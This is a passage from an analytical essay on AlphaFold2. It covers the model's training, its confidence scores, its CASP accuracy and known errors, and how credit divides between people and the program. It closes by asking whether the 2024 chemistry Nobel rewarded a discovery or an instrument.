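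FAPE also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image. The two have the same distances between their atoms, so a loss that compared only distances would score them equally. The mirror-image structure would be wrong, because cells build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids.

The total loss adds several smaller terms to FAPE. One measures how well the network predicts the distances between residues from the pair table. Others score the side chains and the program's estimate of its own accuracy, and late in training another penalizes impossible bonds. A further term measures how well the network fills in randomly hidden entries in the alignment. To do this well, the network has to learn which positions vary together, although the programmers never specified how to measure that.

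### Training data

Jumper and colleagues took the experimental examples from the Protein Data Bank, using only structures released by 30 April 2018. They cut the chains into pieces of 256 residues and trained the network until it stopped improving, which took about 10 million samples and around a week on 128 processor cores. They then trained it for another four days on longer pieces.

The researchers then enlarged the training data with the program's own output. A trained network predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and they kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and the rest from the experimental structures.

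The new network could learn the old one's mistakes this way, but the confidence filter removes many of them. The researchers also cut the chains into pieces and left sequences out of the alignments, so the new network had to reach the same structure from weaker evidence. The new network was considerably more accurate than the old one. The predicted structures therefore improved a method that was already highly accurate when trained on experimental structures alone.

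### The confidence score

AlphaFold2 gives each residue a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT ("predicted local distance difference test"), that estimates how accurate its prediction is there. The test compares the distances between a residue and nearby residues in the predicted structure with the same distances in the true structure. Training used proteins with known structures, so the test's result could be calculated, and the network learned to predict it. For a new protein whose structure is unknown, the predicted result serves as the confidence score.

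Scientists usually treat a confidence score above 90 as very high and one below 70 as low. Jumper and colleagues checked 10,795 protein chains and found a correlation of 0.76 between the predicted and actual scores, so the score is a useful guide but far from a guarantee.

Because pLDDT estimates only local accuracy, it can be high throughout a predicted structure whose parts are in the wrong places relative to each other. Versions of the program made after the 2020 contest therefore also estimate the error in each residue's position relative to every other residue. Someone studying how two parts of a protein fit together needs this estimate.

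### The blind tests

A neural network may do well on old examples because it has memorised something similar. CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, is a good safeguard against this. The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have recently found, or are about to find, but have not released. Teams typically have three weeks to submit predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, and assessors then compare these with the experimental structures. In the hardest category, the protein has no detectable resemblance to any known structure. The organisers choose difficult proteins, so an average new structure in the Protein Data Bank is easier to predict than most in the contest.

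The main measure of accuracy is the global distance test, or GDT. A computer lays the prediction over the experimental structure and finds the largest percentage of residues that it can bring within 1 Å of their true positions, counting one carbon atom in each residue. It does the same for 2, 4 and 8 Å. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula for the final score:

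GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) ÷ 4

Suppose 70 of the 100-residue protein's residues come within 1 Å, 88 within 2 Å, 96 within 4 Å and all 100 within 8 Å. The GDT score is then (70 + 88 + 96 + 100) ÷ 4, or 88.5. A few badly misplaced residues lower the score only slightly, but they could greatly increase the average error.

For more than 20 years, progress on the hardest proteins was slow. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the average score of the best predictions stayed below 40 through 2016. In 2018 it rose to about 60, and DeepMind's first AlphaFold was clearly ahead of the other entries. In 2020 it reached about 90 with AlphaFold2. Scientists generally consider that score comparable to an experimental result, since experimental structures also contain errors.

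The first AlphaFold used a neural network to predict the distances between residues, and a separate procedure then adjusted a model of the chain until it fitted those distances (Senior, 2020). AlphaFold2 produces the coordinates directly, so training can use the error in the final structure to correct every step, from processing the alignment to placing the atoms.

Jumper and colleagues also report the 2020 result in ångströms. On 87 protein domains, the compact units into which many proteins divide, AlphaFold2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best of the 146 entries had a median error of 2.8 Å, about twice that width. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 Å for AlphaFold2 and 3.5 Å for the next best entry. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of residues in each structure for every team.

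AlphaFold2's lead was so large that people suspected something was wrong. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* recounts an online meeting in August 2020, when the entrants were still anonymous. Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said that either the leading group was close to solving the problem or "they cheated somehow". The meeting led a team of researchers to submit another test protein, a membrane receptor from a single-celled organism. AlphaFold2 scored about 80 on it, and the next best groups scored about 55.

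The program also did well outside the contest, which makes cheating or luck less likely. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 chains from the Protein Data Bank that were newer than its training data and had no close relative in that data. The median backbone error was 1.46 Å. This error was somewhat larger than in the contest, but these were whole chains, in which misplacing one domain relative to another can shift many residues at once.

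Crystallographers have provided another check, independent of DeepMind. X-ray scattering from a crystal records only part of the information needed to work out the structure. Researchers can often recover the rest using a model that is already close to the correct structure, but a poor model will usually fail. *AlphaFold two years on* describes many cases where AlphaFold predictions worked, including some where every model built from known structures had failed.

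### Errors at high confidence

Even AlphaFold2's high-confidence predictions can have errors that GDT hardly shows. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) looked for such errors in proteins whose structures were published between December 2021 and May 2022, after the program's training. For 102 of these proteins, they compared the predictions with electron density maps, which show where an experiment found the atoms in a crystal. They made the maps without using the published structures, so the comparison did not favour the experimenters' own models.

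On average, the predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the maps, against 0.86 for the published structures. The researchers also measured how far residues in the predictions were from their positions in the published structures, and grouped the results by confidence score. For comparison, they looked at pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals, since a protein's shape can vary a little with its surroundings.

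| What Terwilliger and colleagues compared with a published structure | Median difference | Residues more than 2 Å away |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, confidence above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| Prediction, confidence 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| Prediction, confidence 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Prediction, confidence below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| The same protein in a different crystal | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The confidence score clearly works, because errors grow as it falls. But even among residues scored above 90, one in ten was more than 2 Å from its published position, twice the rate of such differences between two experiments on the same protein. The figures in the lower rows of the table are less certain, because only about 4% of the residues in the sample scored below 80.

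The predictions were less accurate for side chains. Where scores were at least 70, 20% of side chains were arranged differently from those in the published structure, and 7% of all side chains clearly contradicted the experimental data. For pairs of experimental structures, the corresponding figures were 6% and 2%. The researchers also checked 733 residues that the experimenters had mentioned by name in their papers, which usually means a residue matters for what the protein does. The predictions were no more reliable for these residues, 7% of which contradicted the data.

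These findings are compatible with a GDT score of 90, because GDT counts only one backbone atom in each residue, leaves out the side chains, and has a strictest limit of 1 Å. Terwilliger and colleagues point out that an error of about 1 Å hardly affects a comparison between distantly related proteins, but could affect a study of how a drug fits into a pocket. They recommend treating predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and checking the important details by experiment. When it released the program's code in July 2021, Google DeepMind (2021) also warned that the predictions "will sometimes be in error".

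### Proteins that AlphaFold2 handles badly

AlphaFold2 depends on the alignment, so it does worse on proteins with few known relatives. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy falls sharply when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences and improves little beyond about 100. Their explanation is that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right shape early on, but can refine that shape without it.

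AlphaFold2 also has difficulty with proteins that join others to form a complex, as many do. Some proteins get their shape mainly from the proteins around them, and AlphaFold2 can miss this effect because it receives only a single chain. It is much weaker on chains that mostly touch proteins of other kinds, but it often does well when the partners are copies of the same protein, even if the copies are wound around each other. DeepMind later adapted the program for complexes. *FAFE* (2024) explains that the loss in that version counts backbone errors within a chain separately from errors between chains.

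AlphaFold2 also receives no information about metal ions, drugs or other small molecules that may be attached to a protein. It can still predict their effects on the structure correctly if the sequence makes those effects predictable. In the 2020 contest, it correctly arranged the side chains around a zinc ion, although neither its input nor its output included the zinc. Presumably, proteins with similar sequences in the training data had nearly always bound zinc. The program returns the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, so it is less reliable when a protein's surroundings are unusual.

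Many proteins also switch between two or more shapes as they work, and some have stretches of chain with no fixed shape. AlphaFold2 normally returns one structure, which is at best one of the protein's shapes. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes three proteins from the 2020 contest that experimenters had studied by nuclear magnetic resonance, a method that works on proteins in solution rather than in crystals. For two of them, the prediction fitted the data at least as well as the experimenters' own structure did. The prediction fitted less well for the third protein, which was very mobile.

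Regions without a fixed shape are common in human proteins. Only 36% of the residues in AlphaFold2's predictions for all human proteins have confidence scores above 90, and 42% have scores below 70. Terwilliger and colleagues note that many of the low-scoring regions are probably disordered, and experiments often wouldn't reveal a structure for them either. Such regions have no single correct structure to predict, so a low score there is not exactly a failure. But the contest results came from proteins with definite structures, so they make AlphaFold2 seem to cover more of human biology than it does.

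The effects of mutations are harder still to predict. Many inherited diseases come from a change to a single residue that makes a protein unstable or stops it from folding. If residue 50 of the example protein changes, only one letter in one row of the alignment changes, and the other rows are still evidence for the normal shape. The program may therefore return almost the same structure for a protein that would not hold that shape in a cell. None of the terms in its loss measures stability, so training did little to make it distinguish stable proteins from unstable ones. A doctor can't determine from the predicted structure alone whether a mutation causes disease.

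### AlphaFold3 and later models

Terwilliger and colleagues expected AI methods to extend from proteins to the other molecules in a cell. Less than six months later, in May 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold3, which does much of this. It predicts how several proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions, and small molecules such as drugs. This addresses two of AlphaFold2's main limits, that it left out a protein's partners and its surroundings, although AlphaFold3's accuracy varies with the kind of molecule.

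AlphaFold3 relies less on the alignment and replaces the structure module with a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use. The model starts with the atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step until a structure remains. It does not need to represent residues as triangles or follow fixed rules for side chains, so the same method works for a protein, a strand of DNA or a drug. Diffusion also introduces new errors. AlphaFold3 sometimes produces overlapping atoms or a part with the wrong handedness, and it can predict a neat structure for a region that has none, though usually with a low confidence score.

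AlphaFold3 can produce different structures from different random starts, but these do not reliably match the range of shapes a protein takes in solution. It therefore largely fails to solve the problem of predicting how proteins move. It also predicts structure rather than stability, so it still has difficulty with mutations.

Other researchers have worked directly on modeling how proteins move. *Learning conformational ensembles of proteins based on backbone geometry* (2025) discusses AlphaFlow, a 2024 adaptation of AlphaFold2 that produces a set of likely shapes instead of one. AlphaFlow is orders of magnitude faster than simulating the forces between atoms, but it still needs the alignment and the large AlphaFold2 network. Some newer programs replace the alignment with a protein language model, a network that has learned from millions of sequences which residues tend to occur together,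 so they do not have to search for related sequences each time.

*Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* (November 2026) addresses the stages a chain passes through before it reaches its final shape. AlphaFold2 was never meant to predict these stages. The newer model's loss function includes the overall size of the chain and the distance between its two ends, both of which change as a protein folds. But the 2024 prize was for AlphaFold2, so the abilities of later programs do not count towards what AlphaFold2 achieved.

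### What goes in and what comes out

To use AlphaFold2 on the example protein, a scientist enters a string of 100 letters, one for each amino acid. The program finds the related sequences and any templates itself. According to Jumper and colleagues, one run of the network takes about 36 seconds on a single graphics processor for a chain of 256 residues. A shorter chain takes less time, and the database search adds to the total. The program returns three coordinates for every atom except the hydrogens, and a confidence score for each of the 100 residues.

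## What the people did and what the program did

AlphaFold2 needs no human help between receiving the 100 letters and returning the coordinates. But each run follows more than half a century of work in which people made most of the decisions. Whether AlphaFold meets the conditions of machine contribution and autonomy depends on how much weight we give the run relative to the work around it.

### The problem, the data and the contest

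Christian Anfinsen won a share of the 1972 chemistry prize for concluding that a protein's sequence determines its shape, which meant people could try to predict the shape from the sequence. Hassabis's Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), cites Anfinsen's hypothesis that a protein takes the shape with the lowest free energy, roughly the most stable one. If so, each sequence has a definite shape for a program to find. Biologists had wanted to know these shapes for decades before DeepMind started in 2010, so neither the company's researchers nor any program had to work out that the problem was important.

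Experimenters determined the protein structures that AlphaFold learned from, very slowly at first. When Chou and Fasman tried in 1974 to predict local patterns in protein chains, they had 15 structures to work from. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the Protein Data Bank held only a few hundred structures until the 1990s, when better crystallography made it grow quickly. In the past decade, electron microscopy of frozen proteins has added many more, because it does not require a crystal. Hassabis says the archive held about 170,000 structures when DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold. The experimenters mostly wanted to know how particular proteins worked, and hardly any of them can have expected their results to be used to train a neural network.

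John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP in 1994. Its blind tests kept researchers from deceiving themselves, and also gave DeepMind a score to improve and a measure of how far it had to go. The company's target also came from what experimenters needed. Hassabis said in his lecture that they could use predictions only if the predictions were accurate to within 1 Å on average.

### The clue in related sequences

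Jumper and colleagues cite work on correlated mutations going back to a 1987 study of viruses related to tobacco mosaic virus. In 1994 Göbel, Sander and two coworkers linked such mutations to contacts between residues, and the organisers of CASP thought the idea promising enough to add a contact-prediction category in 1996.

The Academy cites papers from 1999 and 2009 on separating direct from indirect correlations, but accuracy in the contest did not jump until 2016, when DeepMind was only starting its project.

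People, not the program, discovered that a table of related sequences contains information about a protein's shape. This looks more like a discovery about nature than anything else that went into AlphaFold. AlphaFold's designers gave the program the table because they already knew this, but they let the network learn how to use it.

### Why DeepMind chose proteins

Hassabis first heard about protein folding from biology students when he was at Cambridge in the 1990s. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023), an essay on an earlier award to Hassabis and Jumper, quotes Hassabis as saying that he used to note down scientific problems that AI might one day solve. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in Seoul. DeepMind began the protein project almost as soon as its team returned.

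In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis listed what makes a problem suitable for AI: a huge number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate and fast simulator. Proteins naturally have a huge number of possible shapes, but the measure of success came from CASP and the data came from the Protein Data Bank.

Kitano explains why science is usually harder for a machine than Go. A game has a finite set of positions, the rules describe every position exactly, and a computer can evaluate a move with little computation. In science, the possible hypotheses have no clear limit, published knowledge contains errors, and testing an idea may take a slow and expensive experiment. For proteins, people had already removed much of this difficulty. Anfinsen's conclusion narrowed the question to the shapes of one chain, the archive recorded the answers as coordinates,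 and a computer could check a prediction against a stored structure immediately. Decades of other people's work had made this problem unusually like a game, and Hassabis had to notice that.

### The redesign of 2018 to 2020

According to Rothman, the first AlphaFold produced the best structure for 25 of 43 test proteins at the 2018 contest, while the next best method did so for 3. AlphaFold's median error was still 6.6 Å, well above the 1 Å that experimenters needed. Hassabis recalled that the team spent about six months trying to improve this system before he decided that "we needed to go back to the drawing board". For the next six months to a year, the new system was much worse than the old one.

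Hassabis put Jumper in charge of AlphaFold2 in July 2018. Jumper had a background in physics and had spent three years at D. E. Shaw Research, where he helped simulate the folding of small proteins in 2010. He did not expect to have such powerful computers again, so as a graduate student in Chicago he worked on machine learning methods that needed less computing.

Jumper described the main steps of the redesign in his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (2024). The team first set aside the evolutionary data, the best evidence it had, and tried to predict structures without it. They wanted to learn how to build physics into the network, and doing so also forced them to give up their "highly tuned systems". Around October 2018, they fed the distances predicted by the first AlphaFold into an early structure module. The result scored around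 2 GDT points below the published program, but it persuaded them that a network could produce coordinates directly.

The team then started again on the evolutionary data. They trained networks to fill in hidden entries in the alignment, using attention that alternated between working along one sequence and across many. Jumper said this was better than their earlier work almost immediately, which he attributed to the network's operations now matching the scientific problem. Finally, they combined the two lines of work.

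The October trial came before the reset that Hassabis remembers, so some of the researchers were presumably developing the new approach while others were still improving the old one. The team kept working on designs that scored worse because it believed they would eventually do better. A procedure that kept whichever version had the highest score would have gone back to the first AlphaFold.

Many people contributed ideas. The 2021 paper has 34 authors and lists 13 of them as developers of the network and its training. It credits three of those 13, Jumper, Richard Evans and Andrew Senior, with the idea of predicting coordinates directly. In his *Acceptance speech* (2023) for another award, Jumper attributed much of the success to the "creativity and ingenuity" of the whole team.

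Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who reviewed DeepMind's paper before publication, reports in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that the team saved computing wherever it could, through careful design and very good software engineering. He thought the paper contained enough new ideas for six or seven ordinary papers. He had expected to find that DeepMind owed some of its success to using more computers than anyone else, which would matter for the division of credit if it were the main reason.

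### Removing parts of the network

An ablation test removes part of a system to see how much worse the system works without it. Neuroscientists have long used the method on brains, and Rothman points out that engineers need it for AlphaFold2 as well, because someone can know every part of a network without knowing how it produces its answers.

Jumper and colleagues trained several versions of the network, each with some part of the design missing or replaced by something simpler. They compared each version with the average of three complete networks trained from different random starting weights, since two training runs of the same design never perform exactly the same. They tested the networks on the 87 domains from the 2020 contest, scored by GDT. They also used 2,261 newer chains from the Protein Data Bank that had little resemblance to any known structure, scored by how well the distances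 between nearby residues matched.

The researchers concluded that many different mechanisms contribute to the program's accuracy. In his Nobel lecture, Jumper asked which parts had mattered and answered "All of it". But AlQuraishi was shocked that the program did almost as well without the structure module's special form of attention, which accounts for distances in space. By his reading, it also did almost as well without recycling, in which the network runs again on its own results. When the researchers removed both, accuracy fell considerably.

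If AlQuraishi is right, either part can largely replace the other. One reader of his post disagreed, noting that removing recycling alone had greatly lowered the scores on one measure. Rothman says the contributions largely add up to the whole, which does not fit AlQuraishi's reading of this pair. The two kinds of triangle operations also overlap, since a network with only one kind is still highly accurate, though less so than a network with both.

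In a separate test, Jumper and colleagues removed data rather than parts of the design. They ran the contest proteins through the same trained networks again, with fewer sequence databases. Two of the databases contained many sequences from DNA collected in the environment.

| Database left out | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| BFD, which the team had built | 0.4 GDT points |
| MGnify, a public database | 0.7 GDT points |
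| Both | 6.1 GDT points |

The separate average losses add up to only 1.1 points, so each database can usually replace the other. Accuracy hardly changed for most proteins, but it fell by more than 20 points for a few, probably because too few related sequences were left for the program to compare.

These tests are good evidence that human design and data collection mattered, but they cannot show what share of the achievement belonged to people, because Jumper and colleagues also trained every reduced version of the network. Nobody needed to test the complete design without training, since a network with random weights would produce nonsense. Design and training are both necessary, and the accuracy depends on them jointly, so it cannot be divided into a part from each.

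### What no person did

No person chose any of the network's weights. An earlier version of the program supplied most of the final version's training examples, although the researchers decided to use them.

The weights contain knowledge that nobody wrote down. For example, many protein structures depend on hydrogen bonds, weak attractions that hold parts of the chain together. Older programs often used an explicit formula that rewarded a structure for having these bonds. AlphaFold2 has no such formula, but Jumper and colleagues report that it builds hydrogen bonds effectively.

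Experts can only make informed guesses about what else the network learned. The Academy thinks AlphaFold2 is doing more than recognising patterns, because a typical protein has vastly more possible shapes than the archive has arrangements of atoms. It suggests the program has in effect learned how energy varies with the distances between atoms. AlQuraishi suspects that the network relies on evolutionary evidence when it has plenty and on something like general physics when it has little. Both explanations are plausible, but specialists would not have had to propose them if the designers had written most of the rules by hand.

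No person worked out the individual structures either. Hassabis puts the number of predictions at more than 200 million. Looking at each one for a second, without a break, would take more than six years.

### Checking, releasing and using the predictions

People organised the checks on the program's accuracy during and after the contest. DeepMind's staff may also have helped with some predictions during the contest. Jumper and colleagues show the structure of one very long protein, with 2,180 residues, and note that they made this prediction after the contest "without intervention", which suggests that someone had intervened the first time. This is unimportant for ordinary proteins, because the program was accurate on thousands of chains in later tests.

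The program's own contribution to checking was its confidence score, but people had to establish how reliable the score was.

DeepMind decided what to predict and what to publish. It began with proteins from humans and 20 other organisms that biologists often study, then extended the database to nearly all catalogued proteins, in partnership with the European Bioinformatics Institute. Hassabis said the company consulted more than 30 experts on biosecurity and ethics about the risks. AlphaFold could not have considered those risks itself.

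Scientists then chose what to do with the structures. In his lecture Hassabis said that more than 2 million researchers in 190 countries had used AlphaFold. His examples include a group in Portsmouth designing enzymes to digest plastic, a group in Vienna studying fertilisation, and a group at the Broad Institute in the United States adapting a syringe-like protein to deliver drugs. In each case a predicted structure helped the researchers answer part of their own question.

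### Removing the people, removing the program

Without the people, there would have been no program, no data to train it on and no problem to apply it to. Even if they had all left in 2020, after the training, the finished program would have done nothing until someone entered a sequence.

It is less clear what would have happened without DeepMind's team in particular. AlQuraishi first guessed that academic researchers would have needed ten years to match AlphaFold2, while a friend of his guessed two. After reading DeepMind's paper, he settled on at least five or six. David Baker's group came close to AlphaFold2's accuracy much sooner with RoseTTAFold, a program it published in the same month as DeepMind's paper. But Baker's group had seen DeepMind present its main advances at the end of the contest, so this does not show how quickly others would have matched AlphaFold2 on their own. Without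 DeepMind's team, the method would probably have been developed eventually, but not by 2020.

Now suppose instead that the people did all their work but the trained program did not exist. They would have the archive, the alignments and a design on paper that predicted nothing, and they could still find structures by experiment. The archive grew from about 170,000 structures to about 200,000 in roughly the four years before the prize, or about 7,500 a year. At that rate, 200 million structures would take more than 25,000 years. This comparison somewhat overstates the program's advantage, because experimental structures are usually more reliable than predictions and many of the predictions contain long stretches of low confidence. The experimenters would still be thousands of years behind in a much fairer comparison.

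The two thought experiments therefore show that people were indispensable to the method and the program was indispensable to the structures. AlphaFold meets the condition of machine contribution if the decisive result is the structures, which the program produced, but not if it is the method of predicting them, which people produced.

Being indispensable is a weak test of contribution, though. John Kendrew and Max Perutz could not have found their structures without X-ray equipment, but nobody credits the equipment with the discovery. AlphaFold2 has a better claim to credit, because an X-ray machine produces a pattern of spots that a scientist has to turn into a structure, while AlphaFold2 does the equivalent of that step itself. AlphaFold2 therefore seems to have made a real contribution at one stage of the work.

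### AlphaFold on a scale of autonomy

AlphaFold2 belongs at the bottom of Kitano's scale of autonomy, with the tools that carry out separate tasks under full instruction. A person selects the protein, the program predicts its structure, and a person decides what to do next.

This puts AlphaFold2 below Adam, the yeast robot that Kitano considered highly automated but not autonomous, although AlphaFold2's results were far more important. AlphaFold2 produces predictions that are hypotheses of a kind, but unlike Adam, it cannot plan or run an experiment to test them. Its weights also stay fixed after training, so an experiment that proves one prediction wrong does not change its later predictions.

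AlphaFold2 does not decide whether a structure is worth finding, or anything else about the research outside a run, and the condition of autonomy concerns those decisions. It arguably has some freedom within a run, since no person guides how it rearranges a structure. AlQuraishi even speculates that the network may use one round of the calculation to work out where to look in the next. If so, the program directs its own search for a structure.

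In a telephone call on the day of the award, Hassabis also spoke of AlphaFold as a tool, looking forward to what the best scientists could do when "paired with these kinds of tools" (Nobel Prize, *Demis Hassabis*, 2024). Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, begin with AlphaFold as a case of AI contributing to science, and argue that getting from powerful tools to autonomous scientists is more than a technical problem. They think researchers would first have to define qualities such as curiosity, surprise and interest precisely enough for a computer to pursue them.

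### Search and judgement

Stefan Hell thinks a discoverer must recognise what is worthwhile, which is a human quality. He also told Grove in July 2026 that somebody has to understand when an AI is right, confirm the finding in the laboratory and make sure the world knows why it matters.

People did nearly all the work of recognizing what AlphaFold had achieved. The program's confidence score helps them judge when a prediction is right, but it doesn't measure importance. AlphaFold2 returns the same kind of output for a protein that could lead to a new medicine as for one that nobody will study. Biologists had agreed about 50 years earlier that predicting protein structures was important, so AlphaFold's makers were unlikely to miss the importance of a great result the way Hell thinks the Vikings did.

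The best reply to Hell is that searching and judging are separate tasks, and a discovery can be real even when different parties do them. In Kitano's account of how plastics that conduct electricity were discovered, for example, an intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory used far too much of a chemical by mistake and produced a thin film. Shirakawa noticed the film was interesting and worked out how to make it reliably. He then developed the conducting material with Alan MacDiarmid and Alan Heeger, and the three shared the 2000 chemistry prize. The intern's mistake extended the search to conditions nobody would have chosen, and Shirakawa judged the result afterwards.

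But the example also supports Hell, because the prize went to the people who saw what the film was good for, not to the person who first made it.

Krenn and Champion describe a similar division between people and programs. Krenn's group uses AI to design physics experiments, and in 2017 this work produced a new way to entangle photons (link the properties of particles of light). People usually need weeks to understand why such a design works. The search succeeded before anyone understood the result, which suggests that Hell's standard is too strict if he means that nothing has been found until someone grasps its importance. He may mean only that a finding changes nothing until then, which is easier to defend.

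Judgement may also be harder to automate. Krenn's group asked more than 100 research leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate how interesting they found AI-generated research ideas. It collected over 4,000 ratings, but Krenn and Champion write that they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting.

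## Whether the prize rewarded a discovery or an instrument

A Nobel Prize shows that experts consider the rewarded work important, but a prize for a tool does not show that they consider everything it produces important. If the committee rewarded the method of predicting protein structures and not the structures, it would take a separate argument to show that the structures are important enough to count as a Nobel-level discovery.

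### What the committee wrote

In its press release, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote of both halves of the prize that "these discoveries hold enormous potential". In the longer scientific background, it instead called AlphaFold2 "the real breakthrough", found "a multitude of new inventions" in its design and praised the laureates' achievements.

The Academy credited Hassabis and Jumper's team with solving the structure prediction problem only for single-chain proteins, to within about 1 Å along the backbone. It described the folding process as a different problem and a very large subject. Almost everyone would call a law of folding a discovery, but the Academy did not claim that AlphaFold had revealed one.

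The Academy came closest to rewarding the structures themselves when it wrote that scientists had gained access to "orders of magnitude more structural information" almost overnight. Earlier committees gave the prize to Kendrew and Perutz in 1962, and to several other laureates, for protein structures they had found by experiment. Those committees singled out particular structures, but the 2024 committee named no predicted structure as important in its own right, so the case that it rewarded the structures rests on how many there are.

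In his will, Nobel asked for a "discovery or improvement" in chemistry, so the committee did not have to choose between the tool and its results. A much better way of finding protein structures is an improvement even if it is not a discovery. For physics he asked for a "discovery or invention", and for medicine only a "discovery".

Bengt Nordén, the former committee chair interviewed by Scientific American, judges a discovery by how useful it is, how much impact it has and whether it leads scientists to understand more. All three criteria concern the work's consequences, so a tool can meet them just as a fact about nature can.

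### Earlier prizes for tools

Daria Zakharova, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, writes in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that Nobel Prizes have long gone to tested discoveries, not new techniques. Her main argument does not depend on this claim, which conflicts with the many prizes the committees have given for techniques. Five of those prizes resemble the AlphaFold award in different ways.

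| Prize | Laureates | What they developed | What scientists or doctors get from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 1979 | Allan Cormack and Godfrey Hounsfield | Computer-assisted tomography (CT) | Cross-sections of the body, calculated from X-rays taken at many angles |
| Chemistry, 1993 (half) | Kary Mullis | Polymerase chain reaction (PCR) | Many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA |
| Chemistry, 1998 | Walter Kohn and John Pople | Density-functional theory (Kohn) and computational methods in quantum chemistry (Pople) | Calculated properties of molecules |
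| Chemistry, 2013 | Martin Karplus, Michael Levitt and Arieh Warshel | Multiscale models, which combine quantum and classical physics | Simulations of reactions in large molecules such as enzymes |
| Chemistry, 2017 | Jacques Dubochet, Joachim Frank and Richard Henderson | Cryo-electron microscopy | Structures of proteins, from images of frozen samples |

The medicine prize for CT was awarded under the clause of Nobel's will that mentions only discoveries, so the committee evidently read that word broadly. A CT scanner depends on a computer to calculate images that no person could work out by hand in a useful time, yet when a scan reveals a tumour, nobody credits the computer with discovering it.

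Cryo-electron microscopy has the same purpose as AlphaFold, and much of it is computation. Frank developed a way to combine many faint, flat images of a molecule into one three-dimensional structure. The 2017 prize went to the people who made cryo-electron microscopy work, and other scientists get the credit for the structures they find with it. If the 2024 committee followed this precedent, it rewarded AlphaFold as an instrument.

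AlphaFold still differs from all five. A CT scanner and an electron microscope measure the particular object in front of them, while AlphaFold2 receives nothing from the protein except its sequence. Pople's methods and the multiscale models don't measure the molecule either, but they calculate its behaviour from known physical theory. AlphaFold2 uses rules that it learned in training and that nobody can fully state.

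### Rosetta and Top7

David Baker's half of the 2024 prize offers a closer comparison, because the same committee judged both halves at the same time and Baker also used a computer to get his best-known result. Early protein designers followed a simple rule that oily residues belong inside a protein, away from the surrounding water, and charged residues belong outside. In 1988 Regan and DeGrado used this rule to design a bundle of four helices, but it was not enough for more complicated shapes.

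Dahiyat and Mayo automated the search in 1997. They took the backbone of a small natural protein that normally needs zinc to hold its shape, and looked for a sequence that would fold into the same shape without the metal. Their program searched about 10^27 possible sequences. The selected sequence shared only 6 of its 28 residues with the original, and an experiment showed that the designed protein folded much as predicted. But they had kept the backbone fixed, so they could only reuse an existing shape.

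Baker wanted a protein shape that nobody had seen in nature. In 1999 his group had published Rosetta, a program that builds a model of a protein from short fragments of known structures. It makes random changes to the model and judges them by energy, which it estimates from the attraction and repulsion between atoms, the number of hydrogen bonds and the atoms' interactions with water. Rosetta adjusts the sequence and the backbone together, produces many candidates and ranks them by energy.

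In 2003 the group used this approach to design Top7, a 93-residue protein with two helices packed against a sheet of five strands. Its sequence had no significant similarity to that of any known natural protein. The researchers then made the protein, and its X-ray crystal structure matched the design down to the positions of the side chains. The Academy describes Top7 as an entirely new protein "designed by automated computation".

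This description would fit a machine discovery at least as well as anything the Academy wrote about AlphaFold. A program searched an enormous number of possibilities and returned something new, an experiment confirmed it, and the work later won a Nobel Prize. Yet the usual reading is that Baker used Rosetta to design Top7. Anyone who credits AlphaFold with a Nobel-level discovery because a program produced the result should explain why Rosetta had not already made one in 2003.

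One possible answer is that Top7 was an invention rather than a discovery, because it did not exist until Baker's group made it, whereas AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins that do exist. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't make the program's share of the work any larger. Rosetta also predicted the structures of natural proteins for years without anyone proposing it as a discoverer.

AlphaFold predicted more than 200 million structures, while Top7 was a single protein. That scale makes AlphaFold far more useful, but Top7 is better confirmed, because Baker's group tested it in the laboratory and most of AlphaFold's predictions remain untested.

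The best answer is that AlphaFold learned most of its rules, whereas Baker's group chose the terms in Rosetta's energy formula, so Rosetta's designs followed from ideas that people had already put into words. Rosetta also took its fragments from the Protein Data Bank, and AlphaFold's designers built some geometry and chemistry into their network, but the difference is still large enough to justify giving AlphaFold more credit for its output than Rosetta gets. That difference counts toward the machine's contribution but does not make the output more significant.

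The 2024 physics prize gives another reason not to put much weight on the word "discovery". John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won it for "foundational discoveries and inventions" that made machine learning with neural networks possible, so the physics committee applied the word to methods. Some physicists complained that the work was computer science, and some chemists had a similar complaint about AlphaFold. The complaint is weaker against the chemistry prize because the shape of a protein is a chemical fact, whatever field the method came from, and chemists had been trying to predict it for decades.

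### Whether science knows an untested structure

A biologist who downloads a predicted structure gets a definite claim about one protein, which in most cases nobody has tested. Zakharova asks whether science now knows that protein's shape. She sets out three claims that are plausible separately but cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
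3. Scientific knowledge cannot be "strongly opaque", which means that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

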